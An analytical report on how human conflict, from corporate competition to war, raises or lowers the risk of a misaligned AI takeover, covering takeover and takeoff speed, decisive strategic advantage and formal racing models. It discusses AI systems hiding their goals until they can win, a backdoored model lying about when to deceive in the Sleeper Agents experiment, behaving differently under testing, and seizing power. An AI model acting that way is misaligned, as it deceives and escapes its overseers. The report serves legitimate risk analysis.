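# How human conflict affects the risk of misaligned AI takeover, before and after dangerous systems are built

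## Two points at which human conflict could matter

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems irreversibly gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Conflict among humans could change the chance of a takeover at two points. Before a dangerous system exists, competition between companies or states influences whether anyone builds it, how soon, and how carefully. If the system is built and tries to seize control, divisions among humans may help it. For example, two governments at war may overlook the attempt, or notice it and still refuse to act together.

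### Misaligned AI and takeover

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than programming its goals directly, so the resulting goals may not be the ones they intended. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a system as "aligned", roughly, if and only if it acts as its users or designers intend. A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, so harmless unintended goals do not count.

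In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe two ways misalignment can arise. Developers may specify an objective badly and get a system that pursues it as stated rather than as they meant it. Training by reward can also leave a system with the wrong goals, because it shapes what the system does without determining why. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training but may lead to different behaviour once the system is in use. Tests catch only some of these problems, because the most advanced systems can frequently tell a test from real use and sometimes behave differently when tested.

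An AI system would not need malice to attempt a takeover. The usual argument is that power, resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to seek them at human expense. Researchers dispute how strong this argument is. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses no existential risk at all. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, forty percent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This report assumes only that such systems are possible.

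In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith prefers "loss of control" to "takeover", because "takeover" too strongly suggests a single, coordinated effort. The definition above does not require coordination, since many systems acting separately could also leave humans without control. However, people also use "loss of control" for much smaller events. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use it for AI systems that act with substantial autonomy towards objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. They count two security incidents from the summer of 2026 as cases, one at the UK's AI Security Institute and one during an OpenAI model evaluation that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither came close to giving AI systems control over humanity's future. A takeover differs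 from such incidents in its scale and because humans cannot undo it.

### Decisive advantage, takeoff and takeover

Whether human divisions help an AI depends on how much stronger than humans it is. The standard term for an extreme lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, quotes Bostrom's definition of it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The holder of such an advantage could impose its will on everyone else, even if they acted together. AISafety.info, an introductory website, gives the example that humans would win against all the world's chimpanzees banded together, even if there were as many chimpanzees as humans.

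Human conflict could decide the outcome if an AI is too weak to beat a united humanity but strong enough to beat a divided one. A weaker AI might not attempt a takeover at all. AISafety.info suggests that a weak system with unwanted goals might obey, and that one roughly equal to humans might make deals or trades.

A decisive strategic advantage can belong to a state or to an AI, and people often confuse the two. Governments that worry about losing a race usually picture a rival state using a powerful AI to dominate the world. In an AI takeover, the AI itself holds the advantage, and the state that built it is among the losers. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could turn a world of competing states into a hierarchy with itself at the top, but that a superintelligence that escaped control could take the top place for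 itself. A country that races to dominate other states may therefore end up giving the advantage to its own AI.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers have measured it in several ways. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson uses the time between AI that can do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that can do all of them. People call a relatively quick takeoff "hard" or "fast" and a more drawn-out one "soft" or "slow", though a soft takeoff can still be fast by ordinary standards. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* roughly defines a soft takeoff as the Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster.

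Takeover speed is how quickly a single attempt by an AI to seize control succeeds, relative to the time humans need to respond. It often goes together with the speed at which AI improves, since a system that surpasses human ability within weeks leaves people little time to prepare. But AI might also improve gradually over fifteen years, spread through armies, power grids and banks, and then seize control of them in an afternoon. Or it might become superhuman in a month and still need years to build the factories and machines that would let it do without people.

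In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) made the related argument that gradual progress could still leave one party with an overwhelming lead. Kokotajlo later reported, in a review of the essay, an important flaw in one of its key arguments, so the essay is weak evidence that slow progress would probably end this way. Whether or not that argument holds, a slow takeoff does not by definition rule out a fast takeover.

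Whether a takeover is fast depends on how quickly humans can respond as well as on how quickly the AI can act. Suppose an AI needs ten days to secure its position. Governments that share intelligence and trust each other's warnings might organise a response in five days, while governments on the edge of war might need thirty. The takeover would be fast only relative to the second group. A takeover is too fast for human conflict to alter the result only if it would outpace even the best response a united humanity could manage.

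Nobody has observed a takeover attempt, so views about how fast one would unfold rest on argument. In the classic picture, an AI system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, thought failure would probably look different. He described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" and, separately, sudden breakdowns caused by systems that had learned to expand their own influence. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), also expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, as AI models gain influence over social, economic and decision-making processes.

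### Kinds of human conflict

In this report, "conflict" means conflict among humans, from companies competing for customers to nuclear powers exchanging missiles. It does not include conflict between humans and a hostile AI.

Commercial competition is the mildest and most constant kind of conflict. AI companies want to release better products before their competitors do, and safety work takes time and money. But they do not want to destroy one another, and they usually operate under a government that can impose the same rules on all of them. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes stop this sort of race to the bottom, but that this is much harder between sovereign states, which have no common government.

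Rivalry between states covers everything short of fighting, including arms races, espionage and export controls. A rivalry is not necessarily a race to AGI, or artificial general intelligence (AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a state is racing when the goal of reaching AGI before others is the main driver of its AI policy. In 2025 they did not think a race was under way by that standard, and in 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found it far from clear that the United States and China were in one. Fear of a race can still matter if it persuades governments to start one.

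War adds violence, urgency and broken communication. Most writing on AI and war concerns the great powers, a focus that Kempkey and colleagues argue leaves out too much. They examine civil wars, proxy wars, wars involving smaller states and conflicts with armed groups. Such wars are common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which they cite, recorded 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its data begin in 1946. The effect of these wars on takeover risk is much less certain, because it depends on whether the people fighting them can obtain AI capable enough to be dangerous. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their analysis.

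A domestic crisis is conflict inside a country that falls short of civil war, such as mass unrest, a disputed election or a government that can no longer carry out its decisions. AI may itself cause one. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan, warned at the 2026 World Economic Forum that rolling out AI rapidly would bring "civil unrest" unless governments and companies worked together to soften its effect on jobs, as Computer Weekly reported. A government dealing with riots has less attention for an AI laboratory or a misbehaving AI.

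These kinds of conflict overlap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that OpenAI, a private company, opposed certain AI regulations on the ground that they would hurt the United States in a race with China, which brought a rivalry between states into a dispute about business rules. AI can also influence conflict in turn. Rivalry can turn into war, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that destabilising AI developments could raise the odds of great-power conflict.

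### Before and after the dangerous system exists

Human conflict can play one role before a system able and disposed to attempt takeover exists, and another afterwards. A system is disposed to attempt takeover if its goals would lead it to try, given a good enough chance. Being able to attempt it requires access as well as intelligence. A highly intelligent misaligned model on a sealed computer, with no network connection and nobody to persuade, cannot yet attempt takeover, so the decision to connect it is part of how the dangerous system comes about.

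Conflict has an upstream effect if it changes whether, when or how a misaligned AI comes to attempt a takeover, and a downstream effect if it changes whether the attempt succeeds. For example, a company might drop a month of safety tests because a competitor is about to release a similar model. If the tests would have exposed a dangerous system, the competition had an upstream effect. A downstream effect would occur if an AI broke into military networks and two hostile governments blamed each other instead of shutting it down while they still could.

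"Upstream" and "downstream" are labels for a distinction that researchers often draw in other words. Kempkey and colleagues separate the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system from the harm to expect once a powerful one is loose, and say that conflict could affect both. They describe three routes. Wartime pressure may lead people to deploy AI hastily, which is an upstream effect. War may also make a misbehaving system harder to detect, identify as the culprit and stop, which is mainly a downstream effect. Finally, people at war may grant AI systems more information, authority and freedom from human approval. This effect is both upstream and downstream, because it can make a takeover attempt possible and also help it succeed.

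*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the danger into a longer chain of six premises, from building capable, strategically aware systems, through misalignment and power-seeking, to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Everything up to the point where such systems start to seek power is upstream, and the step from seeking power to holding it permanently is downstream.

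### A formula and an example

The distinction can be put as a multiplication:

risk = U × D

U is the chance that someone builds a system able and disposed to attempt takeover and that the system gets to try. D is the chance that the attempt succeeds, given that it takes place. Because D is conditional on an attempt, multiplying U by D is valid even when the same war or rivalry influences both. The multiplication treats all attempts as one, and it fits poorly where humans lose control without anything that could be called an attempt.

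Risk analysts often break dangers into factors like this. For terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues multiply the rate of attempts by the rate of success and the severity of the result. They decline to do the same for loss of control because the evidence is too thin and putting numbers on it would give a false impression of precision. That is a good reason not to use U × D to estimate the risk of takeover. The formula can still show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, and invented numbers work as well as real ones for that purpose.

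The numbers in the following table are invented. In the first two rows, the AI is strong but beatable, so human unity matters. In the next two, takeover is so fast that the attempt succeeds whatever humans do, so D is 1 in both peace and rivalry.

| Invented case | U | D | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beatable AI, peace | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Beatable AI, rivalry | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Very fast takeover, peace | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
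| Very fast takeover, rivalry | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |

If the AI can be beaten, conflict triples the risk of takeover, from 10 to 30 percent, because it doubles the chance of an attempt and makes each attempt one and a half times as likely to succeed. If takeover is so fast that any attempt is certain to succeed, conflict can only raise the chance of an attempt, so it doubles the risk, from 20 to 40 percent.

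The upstream effect even grows in absolute terms as an attempt becomes more likely to succeed. Raising U from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 10 percentage points of risk if the chance of success stays at 0.5, and 20 points if success is certain.

If an AI could defeat all of humanity at once, conflict between humans would not affect D. In the example, it still affects the total risk because rivalry is assumed to raise U by a lot. Rivalry might instead raise U only slightly, or even lower it, if fear of a rival's AI made governments more careful with their own. The question is therefore whether a fast takeover makes human conflict irrelevant altogether, or only once the dangerous system exists.

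## The view that conflict is irrelevant once takeover is fast

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that humans would lose any conflict with an artificial superintelligence, and that the contest would not be close. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI smarter than humans, and Nate Soares is its president. If they are right, it is hard to see why it would matter whether humans were also fighting each other at the time. Together with Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage, their claims support the following argument:

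1. The AI's advantage exceeds the power of all humans combined.
2. The AI acts faster than governments can respond.
3. The AI hides its intentions until it can win.
4. Therefore, a united humanity would lose as surely as a divided one.

The conclusion is an inference from what these writers say. They mainly discuss whether humanity would survive a superintelligence, and they treat human divisions mostly as an obstacle to preventing one.

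### Why an AI might beat everyone at once

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on what gorillas do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to chess, where the best human players no longer have a chance against modern programs. Soares said in the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) that predicting how to fight a superintelligence would be like people in 1800 predicting how to fight a modern army.

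Chess illustrates why human unity might not help. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, the chess program Stockfish is rated 3700, while the highest human rating ever is 2882. The gap implies odds of about 100 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If Carlsen made peace with a bitter rival and they chose their moves together, they would still have almost no chance. The essay also argues that Stockfish wins even though it does not understand every position better than every human. Similarly, an AI could defeat people despite being worse than them at some things.

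But chess players start with equal forces. A new AI would start without an army and would depend on people for electricity and repairs, so it would have to make up the difference with better strategy. AISafety.info points out that this works only where there are many possible strategies. Noughts and crosses has so few that no superintelligence could beat a careful child at it. AISafety.info argues that the real world is easily complex enough, since an AI could combine making money, persuading people, hacking, copying itself and inventing weapons.

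Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* that AIs no smarter than people could still defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in numbers and resources. This argument depends more on speed than the chess comparison does, because humans could win if they reacted while the AIs were few.

### Speed and concealment

If an AI already had a decisive strategic advantage when it began its attempt, the first premise alone would establish the conclusion. More likely, the AI would have to acquire some of its power first, and humans might stop it in the meantime. The second and third premises explain why humans might fail to stop it.

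MIRI's *The Problem* suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. If governments took three days to arrange an emergency meeting, the AI would have had the equivalent of eighty years to prepare.

MIRI accepts that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. But it expects a superintelligence to need fewer experiments, because it would plan carefully and use simulations. It also expects a superintelligence to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can build things and attack much faster than human-sized equipment.

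How much these shortcuts would help is uncertain. If an AI still needed a year to build its own factories, fast thinking would not by itself stop an air force from bombing them. But the air force would have to know that the factories were a threat, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively.

MIRI cites *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by researchers at Anthropic, as evidence that AIs can hide their aims. The researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and it kept the instructions secret when they tested it. It also reasoned, though incompetently, about when to lie to make its release more likely. Because the researchers planted the secret, the experiment is better evidence that tests can miss a hidden goal than that models develop hidden goals on their own. Keeping a secret in a test is also much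 easier than hiding preparations for a takeover from every intelligence agency in the world.

### What the argument proves

If the premises are true, human conflict makes almost no difference to D, the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. Let D(united) be the AI's chance of success against a united humanity, and D(divided) its chance against a divided one. If division never helps humans, D(divided) must lie somewhere between D(united) and 1. It follows that:

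D(divided) − D(united) ≤ 1 − D(united)

Conflict can reduce humanity's chance of winning by no more than the chance it would have had if united. If a united humanity would have a 1% chance of winning, division raises the AI's chance of success by at most one percentage point. If it would have a 40% chance, division could raise the AI's chance by as much as 40 points. The argument therefore requires that even a united humanity would be very unlikely to win, though not that its defeat be certain.

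The argument has no bearing on U, the chance that an attempt happens at all, because all three premises describe a system that already exists.

The argument also applies only to misaligned AIs above a certain level of ability. In the interview, Soares accepted that people might recover from "certain types of early loss of control", but said that at some level of ability between today's systems and the limits of what is possible, "there's no coming back".

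Soares has a separate reason for pessimism about weaker systems, which is that governments and companies respond badly to danger. People used to assure MIRI that nobody would ever let an advanced AI onto the internet, but companies connected their AIs to it as soon as they could. This may well be a reason to expect humans to lose to an AI they could have beaten. But a world that cooperated better might respond better, so this doesn't support the claim that conflict is irrelevant.

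### What the same authors say about races

Yudkowsky and Soares clearly think that rivalry matters before a superintelligence exists. They want governments to stop its development everywhere, and MIRI writes that to survive, humanity must "stop treating AI as a domain for international rivalry". They call AI development "a race to suicide" on *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of their book's website.

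Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, wrote that governments should make clear that "anyone talking of arms races is a fool". He meant that no country can benefit from winning an arms race, because the technology "can have no true owner" and would kill people in the United States and China alike. He was not claiming that races do not matter.

On this view, it makes no difference who wins the race to build superintelligence. MIRI writes that everyone dies whether the builder is a company or a military, and whether it is based in a democracy or a dictatorship. It does matter whether people are racing, because a cautious project that halts does not stop a reckless one from continuing. A race also leaves less time to learn how to align a superintelligence, which MIRI thinks could take several generations of researchers.

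MIRI thinks rivalry raises U mainly by leading somebody to build a superintelligence at all, or to build it decades too early. People who worry about races often say that competitors cut corners on safety, but MIRI thinks carelessness adds comparatively little, because the most careful developer would probably fail too. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find a solution that worked.

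Their remedy is a long global ban on advanced AI development, which *Resources for Chapter 13*, also on the book's website, calls "the only real path forward". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a proposal from MIRI's technical governance team to halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risks.

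Yudkowsky and Soares believe that rival governments would join a ban if they understood the danger. They grant that some state might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. But they think no government would gamble if its leaders expected to die, and they note that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. This reasoning depends on leaders becoming nearly as certain of death as Yudkowsky and Soares are. Soares complained in the interview that other researchers put the chance of death at 25 or 30 percent. A leader who believed those researchers might still race, especially if a rival seemed close to winning.

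Yudkowsky and Soares think that human conflict can lower U as well as raise it, if a coalition uses force or the threat of force to stop a superintelligence from being built. In a 2023 article, Yudkowsky called for governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. In 2025, Soares put diplomacy and monitoring first, then sabotage like the Stuxnet computer virus attack on Iran's nuclear programme, with military force as a last resort.

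Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage itself gives states a motive to compete. Rendall and colleagues list Bostrom among writers who argue that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world, and they warn that this prospect could set off an intense arms race. Bostrom also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, which presents a mathematical model in which competing teams may skimp on safety to win.

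*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage, the United States appears to have a reason to race for it, but that same advantage would make the race extremely dangerous. One of the dangers it lists is losing control of the AI. The belief that superintelligence would be decisive, which makes human conflict seem irrelevant to D, can therefore make conflict more likely to raise U.

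### Doubts about decisive advantage

A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks it unlikely that any single AI will be able to take over the world, because other AIs of comparable power will exist. Wealth, national power and business revenue are all very unequal, but one person, country or firm rarely has more than 80 percent of the total. AIs could overcome this obstacle by acting together, but Barnett expects them to get better at coordinating only gradually. He also expects competing projects to produce AIs that differ from one another, and even copies of the same model might have different goals.

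One reply is that Barnett has picked the wrong comparisons. Power is distributed much less evenly among species than among countries, and humans have nearly all of it. Another is that a misaligned AI with a temporary lead would have reason to act quickly, before humans got better at alignment and replaced it. Both replies assume that one AI, or a group of allied AIs, gets far enough ahead, which Barnett doubts. That assumption fails if several AIs of similar strength exist and some of them side with humans. Human conflict might then matter a great deal, since a misaligned AI could look for allies among the human factions.

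The same disagreement underlies a dispute over defensive technology. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence kills most or all of humanity. He argued that biological weapons, hacking and persuasion were each far from certain to work, largely because people could develop defences. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* replies that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, so the AIs people would rely on to invent defences could choose not to. This reply is good only if the AIs work together, and Barnett expects them to compete.

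Barnett also argues that an AI able to take over might choose not to, because war is wasteful and risky and trade might benefit it more. MIRI answers that a stronger party stops trading once it would gain more by overpowering the weaker one, and that people did not keep "trading" with horses after they had cars. This dispute affects U because it is about whether an AI would attempt a takeover. An AI that would rather trade than fight might still be certain to win if it fought.

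### Doubts about speed

Some critics think MIRI's case relies too heavily on a very fast takeoff. In an online discussion of *The Problem*, one of them argued that the world would be very different if AIs of roughly human ability existed for several years before much stronger ones. The critic judged takeover to be about three times less likely if that period lasted three years.

A defender replied by comparing AI to a dragon that a city raises from a hatchling. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, at some point it becomes strong enough to defeat the army and burn the city. The lessons its keepers learned while it was young and harmless have to work the first time on the adult. The critic answered that the two situations might be similar enough for the lessons to carry over, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

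The dragon comparison is a reasonable argument that slow progress would not remove the danger of a takeover attempt. It is much weaker as an argument that humans could not resist one, because it assumes that the adult dragon can beat the army. A city with ten years to prepare might build better defences, though it might not if it were at war with its neighbours.

### Fearon's countermeasures

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that states could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. His main example is disarming a country with nuclear weapons, which would require finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. The plan would involve thousands of uncertain steps,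 and nobody could test it beforehand.

The defender could make the task even harder by adding decoys or isolating its command systems from outside networks. A general could choose between plans of attack by privately tossing a coin, and an AI, however intelligent, could not predict the result without information it does not have. Fearon also doubts that brilliant ideas would quickly become weapons, because somebody has to build the factories and get many people with conflicting preferences to work together.

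Fearon writes about a state that uses AI against a nuclear-armed rival, and says nothing definite about AIs that act on their own. This matters because nuclear deterrence works by threatening cities that the other side wants to keep, and a misaligned AI may not care about any city. An AI, like a state, would have difficulty carrying out a complicated plan that nobody has tested. MIRI answers that a superintelligence could try many approaches at once and would need only one to work. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

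Some of these defences already exist because states fear each other. Fearon notes that nuclear weapon systems must already be cut off from outside networks to a significant degree. A world without rivalry might have had less reason to take such precautions, so the assumption that division never helps humans may not be strictly true. The precautions would make no difference against an AI that could defeat any possible arrangement of human forces, but they could help against a weaker one.

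Fearon also objects to debates in which people may credit AI with any ability that the laws of physics allow, because no defence could then be good enough. Fearon writes that, on that assumption, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all work on such systems everywhere, by force if necessary, and racing to build one first would make little sense. Fearon sees this as a reason to reject the assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares accept something close to it, and they want governments to stop the work everywhere, by force if all else fails.

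## The view that rivalry makes the first dangerous systems less safe

Many people who worry about AI races think that patient work could make the first very powerful systems much safer, and that competitors will skip some of that work because they are afraid of finishing second. If so, rivalry raises U, the chance that a misaligned AI gets to attempt a takeover, even if somebody was going to build a powerful AI anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They expect even the most careful developer of a superintelligence to fail, so they think it matters little whether developers are careless.

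This view assumes that safety precautions take time and effort, since otherwise a company could take all of them and still win. Rendall and colleagues write that a developer can reach AGI sooner and with less effort by ignoring safety.

### Less time and less effort

The most direct effect of a race is to leave less time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a case where racing doubles the speed of AI progress. Each generation of AI is then the newest for half as long, so researchers have half as long to learn from it before a more capable one replaces it. By the time AI reaches any given level of ability, they will have done less safety work than they would have at the slower pace.

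One objection is that slowing AI down might also slow alignment research, because weak systems may teach researchers little about strong ones, and strong ones can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this seriously, but they reply that racing reduces the safety work done at every level of AI capability. Their reply is right if the amount of safety work depends mainly on time. If AI systems did most of the safety work, the amount would depend more on how much computing power developers gave them, and a developer in a hurry could still do a lot.

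But a developer in a hurry has reasons to use its people and AI systems for work other than safety, such as making its AI more capable or fending off rivals. The temptation grows if AI takes over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. At that speed, a developer that stopped for a month of safety tests would give up as much progress as it used to make in ten months.

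Racing can also make existing safety research less useful. Much of this research tests whether a system is dangerous, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such tests achieve little unless the developer can stop or slow down when the result is bad. Carlsmith calls this ability "capability restraint". A company that finds signs of deception in its newest model a week before a rival's launch may release the model anyway.

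Miles Brundage, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that companies and countries will cut corners by default. He considers it uncontroversial that competition makes high standards hard to keep, since the 2025 safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said the company might relax its safeguards if others did. He adds that it is getting easier to build systems that know what humans want, but harder to ensure that they care, and that solving this may require great care and significant trade-offs. Developers in a race would find it hard to be that careful or to accept those trade-offs.

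A race leaves less time for political and institutional change as well as for technical research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that democracies need time to debate and pass laws, and that institutions need time to adapt. Better AI may help, but it cannot speed up these processes as much as it speeds up research.

### Blocked cooperation and secrecy

No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so governments have a reason to share what they learn about alignment. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make such cooperation much harder. As an example of rivals cooperating, they cite the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

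Governments may be less willing to share safety methods for AI than for nuclear weapons. A lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful, but a method that gets an AI to do what its users want can also make it a better weapon or product. A government might therefore share its tests for dangerous behaviour but keep its best training methods to itself.

Competitors also keep their research secret so that others cannot copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the public then cannot hold developers to account or debate risks it knows nothing about. Outside scientists cannot check the developers' reasoning either.

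Nuclear physics went through a similar change. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that American, German and Soviet physicists at first published important results on nuclear fission in open journals. American scientists began to conceal their work once a bomb seemed within reach. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. People inside the project did check and found the danger improbable, but because the work was secret, everyone else had to rely on them to check.

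### The least careful developer

Even if most developers are careful, one careless developer may decide the outcome. Rendall and colleagues connect this to the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several groups can each take a step that affects everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a one in ten chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe to build. If they judge independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will build it.

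The unilateralist's curse would affect ten laboratories even if they were on friendly terms. Rivalry makes it worse because careful developers may feel they have to keep up with a reckless one, and are less likely to share evidence that could have changed its mind.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That number overstates the immediate problem, since few projects can afford the computing power that the most capable systems need. Theft could give more people access to those systems. Brundage warns that leading AI companies are far from being able to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their systems, and that the thieves might use them more recklessly.

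### Accepting a risk of disaster

Developers and officials might also race even if they know the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They think similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

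They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how large a risk of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times as large. If three powers each took an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 27 percent.

This is a prediction about how officials might reason, and the comparison with Compton is not entirely fair. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so the scientists were no longer racing the enemy they had feared most. But this may support the prediction, because it suggests that people set stricter limits when they aren't afraid of losing.

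Two states can race even if both would prefer that neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the usual case for racing with a table of payoffs. Each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs understate the danger, so they lower the value of a two-sided race from 2 points to 1. A state that is sure its rival will race still does better by racing too, because it gets 1 point instead of the 0 it would get by holding back. They remain unsure whether it should race, because human extinction may be far worse than a rival's victory. If a two-sided race were worth less than 0, a state that expected its rival to race would do better to hold back.

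### The racing model

A table like this has only two choices, to race or not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which competitors choose how careful to be.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum called µ (the Greek letter mu). Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

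score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels don't affect these probabilities, because those teams never finish their AIs.

The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point on a ten-point scale of capability. If µ is 0.1, dropping them all outweighs any difference in skill.

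A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

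Even low enmity can lead a team to take large risks. Suppose an official is sure to win by racing and sure to lose by holding back, and expects the rival's AI to be safe. If e is the level of enmity and p is the risk of disaster from racing, holding back is worth 1 − e and racing is worth 1 − p. The official will therefore accept any risk smaller than e, so with an enmity just over 0.1, the official would accept a 10 percent chance of disaster.

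Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capabilities, and the paper covers three cases.

### No information

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is plausible because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, AI developers know their staff and funding but not how hard AI is to build or which methods will work.

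Since the teams all know the same things, they choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But if the team was going to win anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

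s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ is at least en

disaster risk = 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ is at least en

With µ set to 1 and two teams at maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. With five teams at the same enmity, the risk is 60 percent, because each team has only a one in five chance of winning and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

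The teams would all be better off if they could agree to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a formula for a team's average payoff across winning and losing. For two teams at maximum enmity, this payoff is half the safety level. Each team could expect 0.5 if both took every precaution, but in equilibrium each can expect only 0.25, and neither is more likely to win than if both had been careful.

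### Private and public information

In the private information case, each team knows its own capability, written x, but not anyone else's. Its safety level is:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if x is at least en − e + 1

More capable teams take more precautions, because they can afford to. If k stands for en − e + 1, the overall risk of disaster is:

1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is less than k

kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise

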